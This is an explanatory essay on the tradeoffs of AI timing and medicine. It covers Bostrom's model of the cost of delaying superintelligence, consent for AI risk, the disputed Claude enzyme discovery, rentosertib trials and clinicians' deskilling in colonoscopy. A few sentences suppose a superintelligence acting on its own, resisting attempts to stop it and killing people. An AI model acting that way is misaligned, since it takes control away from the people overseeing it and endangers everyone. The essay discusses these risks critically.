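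This is the same case that came out roughly even in Bostrom's model. The results differ mainly because everyone in the model has a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, whatever their age. Among 8 billion people, that is 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the number he reports. An average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most of the deaths come late because most people alive today are not old. The model therefore overstates the loss of life from a short delay. For example, with a 50% risk and research that removes 1% of that risk a year, launching now is the better choice in the model, but at actual death rates, waiting a year would save about 40 million lives on average and lose at most 31 million. For delays of many decades, the model would understate the loss, because today's young people would grow old.

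Forty million deaths from a one-year pause would still be terrible. People who call for a pause ought to say what they expect it to achieve, since those lives would be lost for nothing if nobody made AI any safer during that year.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people who already exist. On this view, extinction is bad because 8 billion people would lose their remaining years, and the loss of later generations does not make it worse. He leaves future generations for another paper and sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a computer simulation and whether digital minds have moral status. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

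Even a little concern for future generations makes the best delay longer. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for people alive today is 9.4 years, which leaves a 19% risk. If they waited 20 years instead, the risk would fall to 6%, but by the model's arithmetic they would give up about 11% of their expected years of life, a loss many parents would probably accept.

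When Bostrom's paper appeared online, one reader compared the 97% figure with a plan to kill 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The average life span is the same in both cases, yet hardly anyone would accept the plan. The plan is arguably better for humanity's future than the launch, since the surviving 3% could rebuild, whereas nobody survives a failed launch. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that launching below a 97% risk raises life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers match.

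He is right that the model doesn't imply that the risk is acceptable. The comparison still weakens his argument, because it shows that a higher average life span is a poor reason to accept an action, and his more complicated models also rely on averages.

Another reader objected that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's preferences and has a planner choose the date of the operation. Bostrom answered that an analysis of the risks is still useful to a patient who makes the final decision, and that one can study the consequences of launching an AI without settling who should decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a surgeon would normally ask what the patient hoped to get from the operation, whereas Bostrom's model assumes that everyone wants as many good years as possible.

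The same reader pointed out that people also want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait but concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thought AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better, and said most people already use machines whose workings they don't understand. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs the separate analysis he had put off. That is a large concession, since this wish may be many people's main reason to wait.

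In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an excuse. Bostrom's paper encourages people to hurry, but if anyone calls that reckless, he can say he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for which calculations they publish first, especially if a calculation they put off may come too late.

Häggström also doubts that ordinary people share the values in the model. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. A defender of the model could reply that these people are confused and would accept more risk if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism, and it fits the usual definition, since acting on that reply would mean risking people's lives for their own good against their stated wishes. His harshest complaint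 is that the paper never mentions consent.

### Curing disease with narrower AI

Bostrom's calculation is strongest if superintelligence is the only way to avoid dying of disease and old age. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on developing it, reject that assumption. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they argue that "now or never" is a false choice, because humanity could build superintelligence later, once it knew how to do so safely. In the meantime, scientists could use AI designed for narrow tasks to work on gene therapies and cancer vaccines. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a rushed superintelligence would kill the sick people it was meant to save.

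They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, so that later medicine might revive them. This is much more speculative than a cancer vaccine, since nobody has revived a preserved human brain.

Narrow medical AI would reduce the number of people who die while waiting for safer AI, even if it fell far short of ending disease. If it raised average remaining life from 40 years to 100, the best delay in Bostrom's model, with a 50% initial risk and 10% progress, would rise from 9.4 years to about 17. Bostrom agrees with the principle, and imagines researchers finding a way, within five years and without AGI, to slow age-related decline by 90%. People could then wait 50 years for a safer launch and face a lower total risk of dying than they now face in ten years. But he doubts that AI short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials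 and then reach billions of people.

A superintelligence would face some of the same delays. It might design a drug in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make it, and patients would have to take it for years before anyone knew its long-term effects, unless the AI could predict them reliably. Bostrom's models exaggerate the advantage of superintelligence over slower methods because they assume that death rates drop as soon as the launch succeeds.

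Narrow AI also has dangers. Nielsen (2026) argues in *Which Future?* that any deep understanding of biology can be used for both good and harm. Doctors already use modified viruses to deliver gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a severe inherited disease. To design better ones, scientists need to learn to control how a virus evades the immune system, and that knowledge would also help someone start a pandemic.

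Safeguards may not prevent this. Nielsen's example is Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, so it is very bad at designing viruses that infect people. But they released the model openly, and Nielsen thinks others could easily restore the missing ability with further training. Companies developing gene therapies would have a commercial reason to do so.

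His argument weakens the claim that narrow AI is a safe alternative, but it does not favour superintelligence, which he expects to uncover new dangers far faster. Superintelligence also poses a different kind of risk, because it might act on its own and resist attempts to stop it. A narrow tool for designing viruses is dangerous mainly because people might misuse it, and governments can restrict access to laboratories and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

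Narrow AI may not be able to cure most diseases, because some cures may depend on connecting ideas from many fields, which a more general system would do best. Still, narrow AI gives dying patients some hope without requiring everyone else to risk their lives, and societies could pursue it vigorously while they decide whether to take the greater risk of building more general AI.

### Who could consent for humanity

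A patient who agrees to heart surgery risks only his own life. Launching a superintelligence would be more like an operation on one patient that might kill everyone else in the hospital, so the surgeon would need permission from other people as well as the patient.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump a canal bridge that has begun to rise. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks the passengers, who would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies have asked hardly anyone for permission to take their risks. He also warns that risks that seem tolerable individually add up. If each new AI model had a 2% chance of causing human extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

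But informed consent was designed for individuals. If every person on Earth could veto a superintelligence, nobody would ever build one, because somebody would always object. Anyone without a veto, though, would face the risk without having consented. Häggström concludes that the medical rule does not extend to whole societies and that democratic consent should replace it. He would want elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In his later criticism of Bostrom, he suggested that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

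No institution could hold such a vote today, and a majority could not consent on behalf of children, who have the most years to lose. A vote would still be fairer than leaving the decision to a few companies. It would also force those companies to explain the risks to people who had no financial interest in taking them.

In October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, organised their Statement on Superintelligence, which Bloomberg reported on 22 October in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The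 first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and ranged politically from Steve Bannon to Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

Several signatories said they wanted AI to cure diseases. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called for developing powerful medical tools rapidly, but not autonomous machines that nobody can control. Stuart Russell, who also signed, said the proposal was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The statement does not say how much public support would be enough or who would measure it.

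So far, the evidence about public support comes mainly from polls in the United States. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current, unregulated course. The institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,004 likely voters, in which 69% favoured a conditional prohibition and respondents preferred human control to speed by eight to one.

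These results suggest that Americans have not agreed to the gamble, but they should be read with some caution. The organisation that commissioned the polls campaigns for the policy they support. Its president, Max Tegmark, also claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That doesn't follow from 5% supporting the current course, because some of the rest may be undecided. Americans are also only about 4% of the world's population. And someone who wants developers to prove that AI is safe might answer differently if told that their mother could die because of the delay.

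Old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner. But as far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Other people are not good at guessing what such patients want. In a study Bostrom cites of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for them underestimated how reluctant the patients were to lose time.

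If the dying did want to gamble and a majority voted to wait, the dying would have a serious complaint. Mill's harm principle would allow a dying man to take a drug with a 20% chance of killing him, because he risks only himself. It gives him no right to impose the same risk on his neighbours, even to save his own life. But people who asked him to wait for their own safety would owe him something in return, such as more money for medical research and earlier access to experimental treatments.

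## Medical discoveries made by AI and what is left for human scientists

AI already does some of the work of medical research, although it has not yet cured a disease. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude model had discovered a new enzyme system with little human help, and a biologist in Copenhagen replied that he had been studying the same system for four years. A lung drug called rentosertib is much closer to helping patients. Its developers used AI to find both the drug and the protein it acts on, and they are now starting its final round of trials.

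### The enzyme system Claude reported

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a defence bacteria use against viruses, and scientists turned it into a tool for editing genes. Biologists first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA, and Anthropic wanted to know whether AI could find more oddities like it.

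*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists told a group of AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked in 949 sessions over 21.5 hours without human input. They found about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

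One AI agent reported a repeating pattern in the raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature. The system it described consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 short repeats. Anthropic calls it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria.

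Human scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, as repeats do in CRISPR. They have not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system is for. According to *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and Anthropic claimed that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein as parts of a larger system.

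### Who discovered it

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist, disputed even that. Carl Zimmer reported in the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Mestre first came across the enzymes in 2022. A company he advised filed a patent in 2023 that included them and named him as a co-inventor. He then studied them at the University of Copenhagen, where his group nicknamed them "jumbotrons" after jumbo phages, the viruses that carry them. He said his group had identified the repeats and the partner protein over a year before Anthropic's announcement but had not published the findings.

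Mestre's group had also been using Claude for three years. He had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons. He was struck that Anthropic's agents had gone back to the raw data from a 2022 experiment on viral RNA, because his group had analysed the same data a year earlier and shared the unpublished results with Claude.

Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre could still have been first even if all of this is true, because his work was unpublished. The evidence that his group was first is fairly strong. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting his research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said he had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years.

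It is less clear how Claude made the discovery. If Anthropic's account is complete, Claude independently worked out something missing from the published literature, which is impressive even if it came second. If Mestre's drafts entered its training data, Claude was partly repeating a human discovery. Anthropic's scientists may also have steered the search more than the announcement suggested. In *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Mestre says he thinks this last explanation is the most likely and that he cannot show that Anthropic took his work.

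Some evidence supports the third possibility. Zimmer reports that the scientists gave the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases and did not publish their exact prompts. CNN quotes a blog post by Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. But someone can know which enzymes are worth searching for without knowing where the repeats are, and there is no public evidence that anyone told the agents where to find the repeats. Anthropic could help settle this by releasing the prompts and the records of all 949 sessions, and by letting an outside auditor search the training data for phrases that appear only in Mestre's drafts.

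Patients have little reason to care who gets the credit, but they may suffer if the dispute makes scientists more secretive. Mestre told Zimmer that he had "completely switched" his way of doing science because of Claude and is now winding down his projects with it. Shipman said colleagues were asking whether AI companies train on their prompts. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster raised the same suspicion about OpenAI after it claimed to have solved a problem he had been working on with its models. OpenAI denied it. Even if all these suspicions are wrong, a scientist who has to choose between using the best tools and protecting several years of work is worse off than before.

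### Rentosertib, a drug found with AI

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis is a disease in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. It affects about 5 million people, who live three to four years on average after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* by PUMCH, the Beijing hospital that led the trial of rentosertib. Existing drugs slow the damage but cannot stop it.

The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used one AI program to look for a protein worth blocking with a drug. The program picked TNIK, which helps drive the scarring in fibrosis. A second program designed molecules to block it. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* explains that once the structure of one part of TNIK was known, the AI generated molecules that would bond there and fill a deep pocket in the protein. The company's researchers report in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor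 targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* that getting from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months. They then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the drug's first results in patients. They came from a Phase 2a trial, an early test of safety that also gives a first indication of whether a drug works. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to 12 weeks of a placebo or one of three doses: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. Patients could stay on their usual medicines. According to the industry site BiopharmaTrend, the trial ran at 22 sites in China and was double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting the drug.

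The trial mainly tested whether patients could tolerate the drug, and most could, though some had liver problems or diarrhoea. The more exciting result was that forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on 60 mg a day and fell by 20.3 in those on placebo.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual people could shift the average a lot. The 95% confidence intervals, the ranges within which the true averages plausibly lie, ran from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60 mg group and from −116.1 to 75.6 for placebo, so they overlap. Twelve weeks is also a short time in a disease that lasts for years. The medical news site AJMC reported that the researchers called for longer trials in larger and more varied groups.

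On 7 July, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a Phase 3 trial of its AI-designed drug rentosertib. Regulators usually require a large trial of this kind before approving a drug. It will compare rentosertib with placebo in about 320 patients over 52 weeks, according to PharmaShots' *Insilico Medicine Advances AI-Designed IPF Drug Rentosertib into P-III Trial*. Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that the company decided to skip the usual intermediate trial in China. The Phase 3 trial will therefore be the first good test of whether the drug works.

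People still did most of the work on both projects:

| Step | ART | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Anthropic's scientists | Insilico's scientists |
| Searching and designing | AI agents, given five examples by people | AI programs |
| Laboratory tests | Human scientists | Human scientists |
| Trials in patients | None yet | Doctors in China |
| Consent | Nobody to ask yet | Each patient who took part |
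| Approval | Nothing to approve yet | Regulators, who have not yet approved it |

Robots may eventually do much of the laboratory work, but no machine can consent on a patient's behalf, because consent counts only if the patient gives it.

### How quickly AI could end disease

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI more capable than Nobel prizewinners in most fields could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. By then, medicine might be able to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. This period would begin when such AI existed, which he thought could be as early as 2026 but might be much later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help to end all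 disease within about a decade.

Amodei is still optimistic but has become less specific, at least in public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that he told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that he expected "profound progress in the near future" against ancient diseases. He described ART as "preliminary". He had also recently called for slower AI development because of its risks, so he seems to accept that some cures should arrive later than they could.

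Clinical trials are the most obvious obstacle. Insilico chose its drug candidate in early 2021, after 18 months of work, and has spent more than five years testing it. Faster design could have saved at most those 18 months. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, said that AI could not speed up clinical trials (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Amodei's essay is more hopeful. He argued that trials are slow partly because most drugs barely work, so it takes a lot of patients to detect any benefit. The statistics support him. For a standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit, each group needs roughly

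*n* = 16 × (*s*/*d*)²

patients, where *s* is the standard deviation (how much results vary between patients) and *d* is the drug's average advantage over placebo. If *s* is 200 millilitres of lung capacity, a drug with an advantage of 50 millilitres needs 256 patients in each group, one with an advantage of 100 needs 64, and one with an advantage of 200 needs only 16. A drug that works twice as well needs a quarter of the patients.

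Safety testing is harder to speed up, because some side effects take years to appear and others are too rare to show up in small trials. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, researchers need to treat about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, however effective the drug is.

Slow trials delay cures but don't necessarily limit how many there are. If AI produced a hundred good drugs at once and each needed seven years of testing, patients would wait seven years and then get all of them. Testing them all together would require enough money, doctors and volunteers, and a rare disease may have too few patients worldwide for more than a few trials.

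Biology is also hard to work out by thought alone. Scientists noticed the CRISPR repeats in 1987, and regulators approved the first medicine based on them in 2023. For much of that time, nobody saw what the repeats were good for, and AI might shorten that kind of delay. It would help less where the necessary measurements don't exist. DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of proteins because it learned from data scientists had collected over decades. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that when Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, over 20% of the designs worked overall in laboratory tests, but the rate ranged from 90% for some targets to zero for others. Someone still had to make and test the proteins to find out which ones worked.

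Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to doing the fiddly, one-off experiments that a good student does almost by instinct. This may change, as Anthropic is investing in hardware that would let its agents operate laboratory equipment. Even so, a decade looks too short to end most disease unless AI can predict a drug's effects in people well enough to replace much of the testing, which it hasn't done yet.

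### Cures that nobody understands

People understand the AI-discovered drug rentosertib reasonably well, since biologists know which protein it blocks and why that might help. A more capable AI might produce a pill that cures Alzheimer's disease without anyone knowing how it works.

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have always used treatments they couldn't explain, which is a good reason not to refuse such a pill. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully know why lithium steadies people's moods. London was mainly defending AI systems that make accurate diagnoses for reasons nobody can follow, but his argument applies equally to treatments. Patients need careful testing that shows the treatment works.

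He adds that explanations can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. The reasoning was sensible, because irregular beats often came before sudden death, and the drugs did suppress them. When researchers ran a proper trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on placebo. An untested treatment with a good explanation is more dangerous than an unexplained one that has done well in a good trial.

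The usual argument for human understanding is that people cannot repair, extend or challenge a cure they don't understand. Being unable to repair it is the most worrying of these. If bacteria became resistant to an antibiotic that only an AI understood, doctors would have to ask the AI for another, and they might not get one if its owner had shut it down or raised the price.

Scientists can build on a treatment without understanding how it works, but progress is slow. Thalidomide caused terrible birth defects around 1960, and doctors later found that it helped against a blood cancer called multiple myeloma. Chemists made an improved version, which regulators approved in 2005, five years before scientists identified the protein that thalidomide acts on. Once researchers knew the protein, they could deliberately design new drugs that work the same way.

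People can partly challenge a cure they don't understand, because an independent trial can show that it fails. Trials are less useful for predicting which treatments are dangerous together. If a patient takes ten drugs, they form 45 pairs, and nobody can run a trial of every pair. Doctors often avoid bad combinations because they know how the drugs work, for example that one blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down another. A doctor can manage the risk if one of the ten drugs works in a way nobody understands, but would have to guess or ask the AI if all ten did.

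A cure that nobody understands is much better than no cure, and people should use it while they try to learn how it works. They lose no skill by using it, since nobody had the knowledge to begin with. But they may become dependent on the AI, especially if its owner keeps the explanation secret. Lithium was different because everyone was equally ignorant about it and any laboratory could study it. A government that paid for an AI-designed drug could reasonably require the company to publish everything it knew about how the drug worked.

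### What happens to scientists' skills

Human scientists will be able to work out such cures only if they keep learning how to do research. Mestre found his enzymes in 2022 while searching for new reverse transcriptases, and he went on to write a dissertation about them. Anthropic's agents did a similar search in less than a day. Finkelstein told CNN that AI is good at searches that would bore or exhaust students. But a student who has never looked through thousands of dull sequences may not learn to recognize an interesting one. This would be never-skilling in research, and it would not show up for years, because the senior scientists who now check the AI's reports learned to do research without AI.

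There is little direct evidence on whether using AI weakens scientists' skills. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 41 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published around three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations, but research that used AI covered a range of topics about 5% narrower than other research. The study measured output, not ability, and the gap in papers and citations may exist because more ambitious scientists adopted AI first. Still, it suggests that a young scientist who avoids AI to protect her skills could harm her career.

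In the best experiment so far on how AI affects learning, 52 software engineers worked on tasks with a programming library they had never used (Shen and Tamkin, 2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*). Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who worked without it. People who asked the AI for explanations tended to score higher than people who let it write the code. A similar effect is plausible among young biologists, since much of modern biology involves writing code with unfamiliar tools. But the experiment lasted about an hour, so it cannot show what happens over a whole doctorate.

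One often-cited study should be ignored because MIT, its author's university, said in May 2025 that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) reported that AI greatly increased the number of materials discovered at a large company, and that 82% of the company's scientists became less satisfied with their work, partly because they used their skills less.

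Gustavo Sudre, who works on AI and brain imaging at King's College London, told CNN that he does not expect AI to push scientists out of discovery, but he worries that they will become lazy and stop judging for themselves whether a result means anything. Supervisors could guard against that by having each student do one large search by hand before using agents for the rest. This might take a few months, which is not much in a 40-year career, but the delay would be hard to accept if a rival using agents could publish first.

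## Colonoscopy in Poland and whether doctors lose skill when AI helps

Colonoscopy is a good place to check whether experts get worse at a job once AI starts helping them, because many hospitals measure how often their doctors find growths in the bowel. By comparison, hardly anyone measures how well a biologist reads DNA sequences.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths on its lining, called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer over the years, so the doctor removes them. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

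Doctors with higher rates have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer or die of it, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to a medical journal. The letter says this is probably because the rate reflects how carefully a doctor inspects the bowel.

Software can now draw a box around suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. Across 20 randomised trials, it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Those trials did not test how it affects doctors' own ability.

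### A fall of six points

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced this software at the end of 2021. It then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

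| | Examinations | Found an adenoma | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients were otherwise similar, about 39 of the 648 had adenomas that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance.

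The missed growths were probably small. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, and cancer in eight patients in the second period and six in the first. Shazia Siddique, a gastroenterologist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* that cancers and large polyps are much easier to see.

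Patients had little say in this. The researchers did not ask for their consent to the trial, on the grounds that the device was already approved and that colonoscopy with or without AI was routine care. That is reasonable for software that draws a box on a screen, but it does not cover any effect on patients examined without it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy had already advised caution about deskilling in its 2019 guideline.

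Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when working without it. Two earlier experiments fit this explanation. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was also looking for polyps. In the other, doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected AI support.

On this explanation, the doctors still knew what an adenoma looked like but had stopped searching as hard for one. Three months of using the software would be unlikely to erase 28 years of knowledge. A missed adenoma is just as dangerous either way, but doctors could probably recover their attention faster than relearn a forgotten skill.

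### Other explanations for the fall

The researchers did not randomise the comparison between the two periods, so anything else that changed at the end of 2021 could have caused the fall. The workload grew because Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the researchers had no data on how long they spent inspecting each colon.

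Extra work might also explain why the detection rate with AI on was lower than the doctors' old rate without it. If the doctors had become careless only when the software was off, the rate with it on should have been at least as high as before. Hurried doctors, or patients with fewer adenomas, would have lowered the rate both with and without AI. But the same would happen if the AI had made doctors less careful whether it was on or off, so it could still be the cause.

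The patients also differed slightly. More of them were men, who have more adenomas, but they were a little younger, and younger people have fewer. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

Much of the fall came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen by only about two points. Siddique worries that the best doctors lost the most. But an unusually high rate over three months is often partly luck and tends to drop afterwards. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large falls at the centres that started highest.

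Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. He is right, because the study is good evidence that detection without AI fell at these four centres, but weaker evidence that the software, a single product, caused the fall.

### Follow-up studies in Norway and Japan

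Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a larger one in Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because doctors can record this without waiting for laboratory results.

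| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. Neither group performed significantly worse after they stopped using it.

This is reassuring, but the study could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The less experienced doctors had an average of 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and the improvement that should have brought could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase.

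Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If AI makes doctors less attentive, the effect may wear off once they stop using it. That would help a hospital that gave up AI for good, but hospitals are more likely to lose the software for a day, and the Polish results are more relevant to that situation.

In Japan, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their detection rate when they worked without AI. The doctors who were best at finding adenomas kept improving. But the letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* reports a worrying pattern in the same data. Doctors found large adenomas and invasive cancers more often without AI than with it, and the rate for invasive cancer was more than twice as high. The letter suggests that the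 software distracts doctors with tiny growths. The Japanese study was observational, so the patients examined without AI may have been more likely to have cancer, although the letter describes the two groups as well matched.

If they are right, a doctor could score better with AI and still miss more of the growths that kill people. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review of the research, notes that nobody has followed patients long enough to know whether finding more tiny polyps prevents deaths. With AI, doctors also remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, often without benefit to the patient. According to Siddique, the American Gastroenterological Association drafted a guideline in favour of AI in colonoscopy but decided to make no recommendation after receiving many public comments.

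### How often AI has to be available

Even if doctors do lose some skill, AI may be worth having as long as it is usually there. Suppose that AI raises a doctor's detection rate by *g* points above its original level when it is on, and that the doctor's rate falls *d* points below that level when it is off. If AI is on for a share *a* of examinations, the average change is

*a* × *g* − (1 − *a*) × *d*

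Patients gain on average if this is above zero, which means that

*a* > *d* / (*g* + *d*)

If *g* and *d* are both 6, AI has to be available for more than half of examinations.

The answer depends a lot on how one measures *g*. In the randomised trials, doctors examined some patients with AI and others without it. Mori suggested in Scimex's *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals* that these doctors may already have become worse at working without AI. If so, part of the 8.1-point gain made up for a loss that the AI had caused. If that loss was 6 points, the gain over the doctors' original rate would be only 2.1 points.

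| Assumption | *g* | *d* | AI must be on for more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gain and loss | 6 | 6 | 50% of examinations |
| Trial gain, measured from doctors' original rate | 8.1 | 6 | 43% |
| Trial gain, measured after doctors got worse | 2.1 | 6 | 74% |
| Polish results | −3.1 | 6 | No share is enough |

In Poland, doctors used AI in 53% of examinations after it was introduced. The overall detection rate in those months was 24%, more than four points lower than before. If AI caused the whole drop, patients would have been better off without it, but the extra workload makes it doubtful that AI was the only cause. For the less experienced Norwegian doctors, who gained 7.6 points with AI and showed no loss afterwards, even occasional use would have been worthwhile.

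The formula leaves out the timing of failures. An AI that works 99% of the time passes the test easily, but over a year the other 1% could be a single breakdown lasting almost four days and affecting every hospital in a country. Hospitals could postpone most colonoscopies until it was over, but not stroke treatment, so the same loss of skill would be much more dangerous in emergency medicine.

It also treats *d* as fixed. If new doctors never learn to find polyps without AI, *d* will grow as older doctors retire. If *d* reached 18 points while *g* stayed at 6, AI would have to be on for more than 75% of examinations.

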